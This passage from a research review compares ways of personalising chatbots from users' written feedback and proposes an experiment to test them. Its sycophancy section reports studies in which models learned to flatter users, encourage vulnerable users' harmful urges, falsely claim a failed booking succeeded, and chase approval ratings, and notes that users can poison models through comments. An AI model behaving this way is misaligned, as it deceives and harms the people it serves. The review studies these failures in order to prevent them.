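These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the model had learned individual tastes. In tests with simulated users, a model trained on everyone's choices, with no information about the user, won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model. The human study didn't include that model, or one given the participant's choices or self-description in its prompt. Testing a version that used another participant's choices would also have helped to show how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

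### Improving the profile instead of the model

Liu and colleagues leave every model's weights alone and improve the text. Their method, AlignXada, learns written guidelines for adapting profiles to one kind of task, such as work emails:

1. A model rewrites the profiles of a small group of users by following the current guidelines.
2. Another model does the task with each rewritten profile in its prompt, and a program scores the results against known answers.
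3. The scores and typical failures go into a written report.
4. A third model revises the guidelines in the light of the report, and the cycle repeats.

After five rounds, the researchers keep the guidelines that worked best on a separate group of users. In their main experiment, the rewritten profiles were less than a quarter as long as the full ones and improved results for 33 of the 39 combinations of task and model. The average gain over the full profiles was 3.8 points.

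Some of that gain came from the test's design. Each profile in the main experiment combined two unrelated people's histories, so it contained a lot of material that clearly should be removed. With single-user profiles, the gains were 1.3 points on PersonaMem-v2 and 1.7 on the other benchmark. Rewriting also can't restore preferences that the original profile left out, and on PersonaMem-v2 the profile left out two thirds of the relevant ones.

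A program writes the text feedback that drives the revisions, using known answers. Users' comments could replace this feedback, though nobody has shown that this works. The method also needs a fair number of examples. When each report was based on 20 examples, the guidelines improved Qwen3-8B's results on 11 of the 13 tasks. With five examples per report, they improved results on only four tasks, and the average score fell slightly. One person's occasional complaints would probably be too few. Complaints from many users could teach an operator how to edit everybody's profiles, while each profile still holds only its owner's preferences.

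### What each approach commits the operator to

Accuracy is only one consideration. The differences below would matter to the engineer even if every method gave her equally good answers.

| | Profile in the prompt | Separate weights or vectors for each user | Shared model trained to use profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra input per request | Often hundreds of tokens | Little or none | Often hundreds of tokens |
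| Adding a comment | Edit the text | Train again | Edit the text |
| Withdrawing a comment | Delete the line | Train again without it, or discard everything learned | Delete the line |
| What the user can read | All of it | Usually nothing | The profile |
| Replacing the underlying model | Copy the text | Train again for every user | Copy the text and train once |

If the engineer sends 20 requests a day, a 581-token profile adds about 4.2 million tokens a year, while ten vectors per request take up the space of 73,000 tokens. AlignXada's shorter profiles would reduce the 4.2 million to around a million. But an operator that trains for each user has to pay for the training, and pay again whenever the user's preferences change. Parts of the training can take little compute. Thonet and colleagues learned the feature weights for eight users in about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, though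 they still had to fine-tune Llama for each user afterwards.

Thonet and colleagues also argue that training one model per user protects privacy, because the data and the training can stay on the user's own device. This is more private than sending a profile to a company's servers with every request. But the protection comes from running the model locally, so a local model that reads a profile stored on the device would provide it too, without being trained for each user.

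Pooled training makes it harder to withdraw data. Suppose the engineer had taken part in PRISM and later asked the researchers to remove her data. They could quickly delete her ten numbers, but her ratings would also have helped shape the weights that all users share.

People seem to care about having a say in what a system learns. *PRISM-X* asked participants how useful and comfortable they found six sources of information for personalisation, and how much control each left them. On a scale of 0 to 100, instructions they had written themselves averaged 76, their ratings of answers 73, their full chat history 64, their demographic details 61, psychological traits 50, and physical reactions recorded by a camera 36. The survey didn't ask about comments on particular answers, but users also give those deliberately. An operator that extracts such comments from old conversations is closer to using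 the chat history, which participants rated lower.

The engineer can also catch mistakes in a profile that she can read. If a summary says "prefers short answers to all questions", she can add "about databases". She can't do that with ten vectors. FaST falls between the two because its features have names. An operator could tell her that the model has learned to avoid humour and let her switch that feature off.

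Text again has the advantage when the operator moves to a new model. A profile can be copied across, though its effect may change, while vectors and adapters trained for one model generally don't work in another. For work emails, AlignXada's rewritten profiles raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 12.5 points but slightly lowered that of Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. FaST's feature weights should also remain usable, since they score answers from any model, but the new model would need training against them.

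Whichever method an operator uses, the operator has good reason to keep the original comments, with their dates and the answers they were about. A better model might summarise them differently, and an operator that has kept only a profile or a set of weights can't check what the engineer wrote.

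## Experiments that separate the possible explanations

Suppose an operator trains a model on the database engineer's comments, and the trained model's answers then win 58% of comparisons with the old model's. At least five things could have produced that result:

1. The content of her comments taught the model to be brief and skip the basics.
2. The verdicts were enough. The model learned which of its old answers had failed, and a thumbs down would have taught it as much.
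3. A stronger model wrote the revised answers, and the trained model learned to imitate it.
4. Training made the answers better, or just longer, in ways that nearly everyone likes.
5. The judge liked the new answers, but the engineer wouldn't have.

Only the first explanation is a reason to collect written comments instead of clicks. Even if that explanation is right, the model might have learned something that suits every user, such as getting to the point sooner.

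### The dispute over content

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint improves a new answer. They took 1,000 complaints each from LMSYS and WildChat and had GPT-4o-mini answer each original request twice, once given only the request and once also given the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two new answers, with or without the complaint in its input.

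| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint in view | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint in view | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats the old one | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Answer using the complaint beats the old one | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Answer using the complaint beats the fresh one | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The first row shows the effect of a stronger reviser alone. GPT-4o-mini's answers easily beat the older chatbots' answers, even though it saw no feedback.

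In the last row, the low figures with the complaint hidden are easy to explain. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a recipe without cheese looks like an odd answer to the original request. The 48% is more surprising, because the reward model's input included the complaint and the model still showed no preference for the answer that took it into account.

Two features of the test may have lowered that figure. Unlike the fresh answer, the informed answer was written after GPT-4o-mini had read both the complaint and a weak model's old answer, and it may have kept some of the old answer's faults. The reward model read the request, the complaint and the new answer, but not the old one, so for a complaint like "Too long" it couldn't check whether the new answer was shorter.

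Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on such answers. GPT-4 scored them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
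| Old answers, labelled good or bad from users' verdicts | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Fresh answers to random requests raised Mistral's WildBench score by 75 points, so most of its improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of content. Content raised both models' MT-Bench scores by about half a point, but it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score by 4.6 points and Mistral's by 19.9. Mistral's WildBench score still ended far above where it started, while Vicuna's ended slightly below. With LMSYS data, content improved only Vicuna's MT-Bench score, by 0.15, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

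The paper's significance tests compare each method with training on random requests, so none directly measures whether the complaints helped. The MT-Bench differences that the paper counts as support include a significant loss, for Mistral with LMSYS data (5.86 against 6.02).

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unstated preferences makes it follow such requests less closely. If they are right, the model is applying its training too broadly, by guessing at preferences even when the request is explicit.

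### Fixing the problem without pleasing the judge

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the content of feedback helps, but that automatic judges do not detect the benefit. Their design removes one of the weaknesses above, because both revisers saw the old answer but only one saw the comment. They used 1,000 comments from real conversations, after filtering out those about a single user's tastes or circumstances.

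Gemini 3.1 Pro first judged whether each revision had addressed the comment. Then, without the comment, it chose the better of the two revisions.

| | Gemini 3 Flash as reviser | Qwen3-8B as reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the comment without having seen it | 70% | 26% |
| Addressed the comment after seeing it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without the comment | 55.4% | 51.8% |
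| Judge preferred the revision made with the comment | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the comment when only that one had addressed it | 34.0% | 54.0% |

The last row is the main evidence against the judge. In 215 cases, only the informed Gemini revision addressed the user's complaint, and the judge picked that revision about a third of the time.

To find out why, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, so they knew what a correct revision had to contain. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts, so it deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, preferred Qwen's corrected answer to its uncorrected one 87.7% of the time when Gemini could have fixed the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it would have needed the comment to do so. Models seem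 to have more trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made unaided.

The judge also seems to reward polish. Revisers without a comment focused more on tone and formatting, while revisers with a comment more often changed facts or logic, or added missing content.

### How far the reply succeeds

The results on planted errors are convincing. Two annotators reviewed samples of the automatic checker's decisions about whether a revision had fixed the problem. On planted errors, their agreement with the checker had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On real comments, kappa was only 0.24. The 89% and 70% figures, and the claim that the judge chose wrongly in two thirds of those 215 cases, therefore depend on a checker with which people often disagreed.

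The definition of success also favours the informed reviser, who had read the same comment as the checker. If a user wrongly insists that 91 is a prime number, a revision that accepts the claim addresses the comment but makes the answer worse. The checker had instructions to look for new mistakes, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation for real comments. It suits comments about taste better than comments about facts, since a user can hardly be wrong about whether she likes bullet points, but their filter was meant to remove comments about taste.

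Human annotators didn't settle the question either. They found it too hard to compare two long answers on unfamiliar subjects, and said they couldn't rule out new errors in the revisions. The engineer would find it much easier to judge two answers about her own query.

Judge bias explains some of Liu and colleagues' results better than others. It fits the 19%, where the scorer wasn't shown the complaint, but not the 48%, where it was. It might also explain part of the loss on WildBench, if models trained on informed answers write less polished prose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they only revised answers, without training a model. Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that a comment's content helps a model repair the answer the comment was about. Neither shows that the content improves answers to later requests, and neither concerns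 individual preferences.

### How much a bare verdict can do

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the reviser was told about a planted error. A model wrote three versions of each comment. One explained how to fix the error, another only identified the problem, and the shortest was little more than "Wrong."

| What the reviser knew | Fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
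| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both revisers, the verdict alone produced about a third of the improvement that full instructions did, though this share is approximate because the middle rows come from a smaller sample. Comparing comments with no feedback at all therefore overstates the effect of their content, because some of the improvement comes from the verdict.

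*Seq@K* (2026), which tests agents that retry a task after feedback, found less value in verdicts. On one of its benchmarks, agents told only that they had failed fixed about as many unmet criteria as agents that tried again without being told. Critiques from a model that hadn't seen the grading criteria were no better, but critiques from a model that had seen them led to many more fixes. In coding, the verdict alone did help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could work out why its program had failed.

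So the content of feedback matters most when the model couldn't have inferred it alone. That is encouraging for personal comments, because the engineer has information about her own taste that the model lacks, like the critic who has seen the grading criteria. For example, the model can't infer from its own answer that she knows what an index is.

Models can also learn from verdicts, at least for a while. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small Qwen3 models shopped for simulated users and trained each night, mainly on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the users' requests and reactions alone. When the second model accepted only clear verdicts, four of five runs stayed close to runs trained on the true outcomes for two weeks, but the advantage was gone by day 60. An earlier version wrongly counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed.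 An experiment on comments therefore needs to include a model trained on verdicts alone, with those verdicts read correctly.

### Replacing the user with a stranger

The content of comments can help a model even when it isn't personal to the user. The obvious check is to replace the engineer's comments with someone else's, but the result depends on whose comments are used. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) showed this for a simpler task in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user. They then changed whose articles it saw.

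| Articles available to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained to use them | 74.5% |
| None, in a model trained without them | 77.1% |

Swapping in a random user's articles lowered the score by 10.1 points, but most of that loss came from the change of topic, so it is weaker evidence of personalisation than its size suggests. When the model received only the six articles' category labels, without any text, the gap between the user's own and a random user's was still 8.7 points, or 86% as large. The last two rows give two estimates of the articles' value. Taking the articles away from a model that had learned to rely on them gives 4.8 points, which overstates their value. The fair comparison, with a model that never had them, gives 2.3.

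For users the model hadn't trained on, the advantage over a similar user's articles was only 0.65 points, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 2.2. Predicting a news category depends less on personal taste than writing an answer does, so comments might show a larger personal effect. A similar user is still a better control than an arbitrary one, because if the stranger comments only on recipes, those comments may confuse the engineer's model for reasons unrelated to her preferences.

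*Less Is Personal* (2026) offers a stricter procedure. It matches each of a user's records with similar records from three other people and discards any record without good matches. The aim is to keep the subject and relevance of the material roughly the same while changing the person it comes from.

Hong and colleagues used a related control in *UXBench Pro*, but they varied the profile given to the reward model and kept the answers fixed. The reward model compared answers that assistants had written with and without a profile of the user. With no information about the user, it scored the answer written without the profile higher 62.5% of the time. With the user's true profile, that figure fell to 54.8%, a shift of 7.7 percentage points towards the personalised answer. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that shift.

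A little over half of the change therefore depended on matching the profile to the right user, and the rest would have appeared even with the wrong details. The share due to matching was 66% for users who gave a lot of both positive and negative feedback, and 34% for those who gave almost none. In a separate test against real users' choices, an empty placeholder changed the reward model's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so extra text alone probably doesn't explain the rest. Describing any user at all may make a judge more tolerant of answers that look personalised.

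Experiments can also compare personalisation with giving everyone the single best option, rather than with using a stranger's comments. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) does this with joke ratings from 48,447 people. Choosing among ten popular jokes on the basis of a person's other ratings improved the expected rating by 0.134 points out of 5 over giving everyone the favourite, a real but small benefit. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the favourite joke is the best model that pooled training can produce, which is much harder to beat than a model with no further training.

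### Why simulated users can't settle it

Simulated users can judge thousands of answers cheaply. To test whether they could replace real participants, *PRISM-X* repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing each person. In the easier version, GPT-4o ranked the four models based on the real person's conversations. In the harder version, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. A τ of 0.22 means that two rankings agree on about 61% of pairs.

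| Compared with the person's own ranking | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Yet both versions reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. A simulator can match average preferences with hardly any information about individual users. *PRISM-X* reports odds that imply about a third of real rankings put the most popular model first. Always naming that model, without reading a profile, would have worked about as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations.

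The version of the simulation given the real conversations also reversed the order of the top two models, the individually tuned one and the one trained on everyone's ratings. Comparing these two models measures the value of individual training, but the difference between them was too small for the simulation to rank them correctly.

GPT-4o was also more biased towards the model listed first after its own conversations, ranking that model best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last best in 7.2%. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring one model overall, but the judgements still contain very little information about the person.

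Simulated users also write unlike the people they represent. On a ten-point scale for naturalness, an automatic grader gave real messages an average of 7.3 and simulated ones 2.3. The simulated users often repeated details from their profiles word for word. A model trained on such messages therefore receives the profile piece by piece, and real users seldom provide that information. Newer simulators may be more faithful, but anyone using one should first check it against real individuals' choices.

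LLM judges have a similar weakness even when they aren't role-playing anyone. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, people judged 54.6% of personalised answers to be no better than generic ones, while the LLM judges widely rated them as better. The answers came from recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An LLM judge may rate an answer higher because it repeats the user's details, even when a reader would find them irrelevant.

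### An experiment with the comments' authors

None of these studies gives the same comments to a model in different ways and has the people who wrote them judge the results. An experiment that did so could run as follows:

1. Several hundred people use one chatbot for a few weeks and comment when they feel like it. The researchers keep every request, answer and comment.
2. For each person, the researchers prepare the versions of the model described below.
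3. A few weeks later, the person writes new requests, and the different versions answer them.
4. The person compares the answers in pairs, without knowing which version wrote which.

The ten versions differ in how the model receives feedback and what the feedback contains. In nine of them, the model receives feedback through the prompt, the weights or both, and the feedback consists of the person's own comments, their verdicts alone or a stranger's comments. In the tenth, the model receives no feedback.

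The starting model revises its own old answers, and SFT then trains it to give the revised answers straight away. Because the same model does the revising, a stronger reviser can't explain any improvement. In the version with the engineer's own comments, the model reads "Too long, and I already know the basics" before revising. In the version with verdicts, it is told only that she was dissatisfied. In the third version, it revises its old answers to the stranger, using the stranger's comments. All three versions use the same number of examples and amount of training.

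Researchers should choose a stranger who asked about similar subjects, complained at a similar rate and wrote comments of similar length, but they shouldn't match on tastes. If the engineer's stranger also likes short, advanced answers, the comparison will hide the effect it is meant to find.

The researchers should design the prompt as carefully as the training. They should try several ways of presenting past comments, including summaries and retrieval, on people outside the main experiment and use the one that works best. Otherwise the trained model might do better only because the prompted model had a badly written prompt.

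Length is harder to handle, because people in *PRISM-X* tended to choose longer answers. The researchers could have each version write several answers, then compare one from each whose lengths differ by less than 10%. But for the engineer, this would remove part of what the model should have learned from her comment "Too long". A second set of comparisons at natural length would show how much the matching removed. If the version trained on her comments wins because its answers are shorter, and the version trained on a stranger's comments doesn't, the shorter answers should count as successful learning rather than a length bias.

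The judging could follow *Less Is Personal*, in which annotators read a user's history and answered separate questions about whether an answer did the task, whether its style suited the user and which answer they preferred overall. Here the user would answer these questions herself. Showing her a few pairs of answers again in the opposite order would measure how consistent she is. The researchers could also have an LLM judge compare the same pairs and see where its choices differ from hers.

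### What each comparison would show

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Own comments against own verdicts | The content of the comments |
| Own comments against a stranger's | What is specific to this person |
| Own verdicts against no feedback | The verdicts, along with the effect of extra training |
| A stranger's comments in the weights against no feedback | Improvements that would suit most people |
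| Own comments in the weights against the prompt | Which of the two serves the user better |
| Own comments in both against the prompt alone | What training adds for an operator who already stores comments |
| The author's choices against the LLM judge's | The judge's taste |

One further version, trained on revisions that the model made without any feedback, would separate the verdicts from the extra training.

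The numbers in the next table are invented to show one way the results might turn out. Each is the share of comparisons won against the version with no feedback.

| Feedback | Prompt | Weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own comments | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| Own verdicts | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| A stranger's comments | 48% | 57% | 55% |

Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that training had learned the users' preferences better than prompting, by 60% to 57%. The last row suggests otherwise. A model trained on a stranger's comments wins 57%, so only three points of the trained model's advantage are personal. In the prompt, the personal difference is nine points. If W(s, c) is the win rate with feedback s in channel c, the comparison between channels is

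$$D = \big[W(\text{own}, \text{weights}) - W(\text{stranger}, \text{weights})\big] - \big[W(\text{own}, \text{prompt}) - W(\text{stranger}, \text{prompt})\big]$$

Here D is 3 − 9 = −6 points. With these results, the operator should train one shared model on everyone's comments and keep each user's own comments in the prompt.

If instead a model trained on the stranger's comments won only 50% of comparisons, ten points of the advantage from training on the user's own comments would be specific to that user, D would be +1, and training a model for each user might be worth the cost. If a model trained on verdicts alone won 60%, the operator could replace the comment box with a thumbs-down button, at least for training.

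Subtracting two versions' win rates against a third gives only a rough comparison, because versions that beat the third by the same margin can still differ when people compare them directly. For the most important comparisons, participants should see the two versions side by side.

### How many people it would take

If two versions are equally good, each should win half of the comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of independent comparisons has to be about

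$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a win rate of 55%, this gives about 780 comparisons. For 52% it gives about 4,900, because halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. *PRISM-X* estimated a 51% win rate for individual tuning over pooled tuning, which would take almost 20,000 comparisons to detect.

Comparisons by the same person aren't independent, since some people will benefit much more than others. If each person makes m comparisons, and any two by the same person have a correlation of r, the total number of comparisons has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Detecting 55% then takes about 1,480 comparisons from 148 people, and detecting 52% takes about 9,300 from 930. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and a pilot study should measure the actual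 value.

Having each person make more comparisons reduces the number of people the experiment needs, but never below 78. With 50 comparisons each, it would need 92 people and about 4,600 comparisons in total.

These figures are for one comparison between two versions. Testing whether the personal effect is larger in the weights than in the prompt requires comparing two win rates, each with its own error. If participants compare their own version with the stranger's in each channel, detecting a difference between win rates of 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 independent comparisons per channel. With ten comparisons per person in each channel and the same correlation, that requires about 300 people, or somewhat fewer if the people who benefit most in one channel also benefit most in the other.

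The choice of requests matters as much as the number of people. Suppose the engineer's comments are relevant to only a quarter of her new requests, and the better version wins 60% of comparisons on those and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is then 52.5%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 3,100 independent comparisons. Fewer than 200 would be enough if they covered only the relevant requests. Before showing people any answers, the researchers could ask them to mark which requests their old comments apply to. The remaining requests would still be useful, because a version that loses on them has applied the comments too widely.

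An experiment of this size is feasible. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 people for sessions that averaged 52 minutes and paid them £12 an hour. Only three small adapters would have to be trained per person, or 900 for 300 people, because the versions that use both channels can combine an existing adapter with an existing prompt. The hard part would be collecting enough unprompted comments from each person, since people may invent reasons when they have to give them.

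## When users' approval rewards the wrong behaviour

When people judge their own personalised models in an experiment, the results measure what they approve of, which may not be what helps them. For example, database indexes speed up many searches but slow down writes, because the database has to update every index when a row changes. Suppose the database engineer believes that indexes speed up everything, and asks whether to index all 40 columns of a busy orders table. She replies "Exactly what I thought, thanks!" if the chatbot says yes, but "No, that's wrong" if it explains that this would slow down writes. A model trained on her approval will learn to recommend the extra indexes, even though she wants a fast database and they would make it slower.

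Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines as agreeing when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By that definition, giving the engineer short answers isn't sycophantic, because she can choose the length, but agreeing with her when she is wrong about how an index affects writes would be, because that is a question of fact.

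Even a modest bias in approval can grow with repeated training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring ones. For a simple version, suppose users praise a share a of the answers that agree with a false claim and a smaller share c of the answers that correct it. The operator trains the model on praised answers only, until it reproduces their mix, and then repeats the process. If the model starts by agreeing in a share q₀ of its answers, its share after k rounds, qₖ, satisfies

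$$\frac{q_k}{1-q_k} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{a}{c}\right)^k$$

A model can learn to agree with a false claim even when users praise most of its corrections. If it initially agrees 20% of the time (q₀), and users praise 90% of the replies that agree (a) and 60% of those that correct the claim (c), it agrees 27% of the time after one round of training and 56% after four.

### What people praise

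Most of the evidence on approval comes from ratings, but Liu and colleagues looked at written praise from real users. From each of the LMSYS and WildChat collections, they took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored their toxicity with an automatic tool. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to bypass the model's safety training, and praised it to encourage it to go further.

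The effect was small. In WildChat, the praised requests also had the highest average quality. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before praise as before complaints. But a few comments can do a lot of damage, as complaints about justified refusals did to Peng and colleagues' scorer.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to search more than 500,000 conversations rated by real users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average. This was also true when users had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably without knowing it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant wrote, and these users often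 expressed regret. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort beliefs.

How much people reward agreement varies with the dataset and the kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets of human choices. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Often the agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. More worryingly, the margin in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points when the user made a false claim about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Chatbot Arena collects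 votes from people who bring their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators to study differences in values. Training on users' reactions is closer to the Chatbot Arena case.

### Training on ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. The researchers had gullible users reward encouragement and the others reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while still giving everyone else sound advice. In another setting, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket after the booking failed, because users couldn't see the error. The researchers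 designed this feedback to be exploitable, so the results show what a model can learn from such feedback but not how often real people give it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the reward used in training. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update also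 changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear from this account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, changing only the weight on this reward, and had each version answer at least a million prompts from real users. Helpfulness in the table is the score from a second reward model, trained on annotators' choices.

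| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about one answer in a thousand, often at the end of a friendly chat. Answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the version with the most weight on hearts started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage bad advice about indexes.

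Users' approval can reward good and bad changes together. In *PRISM-X*, where the fine-tuned models had learned from ratings, GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10 on several traits. One of these, relationship-seeking, means acting like a friend rather than a tool. The second column of numbers shows how much each extra point of a trait added to participants' ratings out of 100, with answer length and the other traits held constant.

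| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of trait |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and needless agreement | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.88 |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points to the fine-tuned models' ratings, flattery 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These are correlations, but they suggest that people mainly rewarded specificity, which is useful, and got flattery along with it. When either the participant or the model became more flattering, the other tended to do the same in the next turn. More flattering simulated users made the model less flattering, so tests that rely on simulated users could miss this problem.

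Sycophancy can also arise before preference training, and users' approval isn't necessarily its main source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three families of open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned from general preference datasets, not from the reactions of a product's own users, so the result doesn't contradict Meta's. But it means an operator who ignores users' approval may still end up with a sycophantic model.

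Keeping feedback out of the weights doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the request raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

### Whether written reasons help

A comment can reveal a bad reason for approval. If an engineer writes "Exactly what I thought, thanks!", her comment suggests that she liked the answer because it agreed with her, whereas a thumbs up could just as well mean that the answer was clear. The operator can then check whether what she thought is true. The operator can also separate her factual claims from her preferences. If she writes "Too long, and indexes speed up writes too", she is wrong about indexes, but her comment is still good evidence that she wanted a shorter answer.

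But a comment can also mislead a model in ways that a rating can't. A thumbs down on a correct answer makes that answer less likely, while a comment such as "No, indexes speed up writes too" also gives a reviser a false claim to write instead. Hindsight self-distillation would have a similar effect if the model defers to the user, by lowering the probability of the words that explain how indexes slow down writes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which casual feedback, the kind most users write, swayed models more than formal criticism did, even when the casual feedback included no justification.

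Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their method as robust to irrelevant messages, but that doesn't cover false corrections, which are relevant. Their stated ideal, a model that maximises the reward of the user it is talking to, also doesn't distinguish her values from her mistaken beliefs. None of these studies compares the sycophancy of a model trained on comments with that of a model trained on ratings, so they can't show which kind of feedback leads to more sycophancy overall.

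Some people will write feedback to corrupt a model. Ratings only let them push for or against answers the model has already given, but in a comment they can ask for something it would never have written unprompted, and a reviser may supply it. If the operator pools comments for training, the result affects every user. Williams and colleagues also warn that users could train a model, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only when it detects their profile, which general tests would probably miss. However, an operator can screen comments for openly harmful requests more easily than it can detect malicious ratings, because a malicious thumbs up looks like any other.

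### What changed over five days

Some effects on users may appear only with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (September 2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had no information about the user. For the second, its prompt included summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and for the third, a summary of a survey the user had completed.

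In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and more useful. Their ratings rose just as fast for a chatbot that remembered nothing as they did with personalisation, so rising ratings over a week don't prove that a model has learned someone's preferences. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the change to repeated exposure, but without a group that used no chatbot, they can't rule out an effect of answering the same questions every day.

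People in the first two groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group stayed about as comfortable as before with friends and experts, although its difference from the unpersonalised group was statistically significant only for experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a survey feels more like a machine than one that remembers yesterday's conversation, which makes it a less natural substitute for a person. The study personalised the chatbots only through the prompt and didn't measure sycophancy, so it can't show what happens to people who spend months with a model trained on their approval.

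### Safeguards

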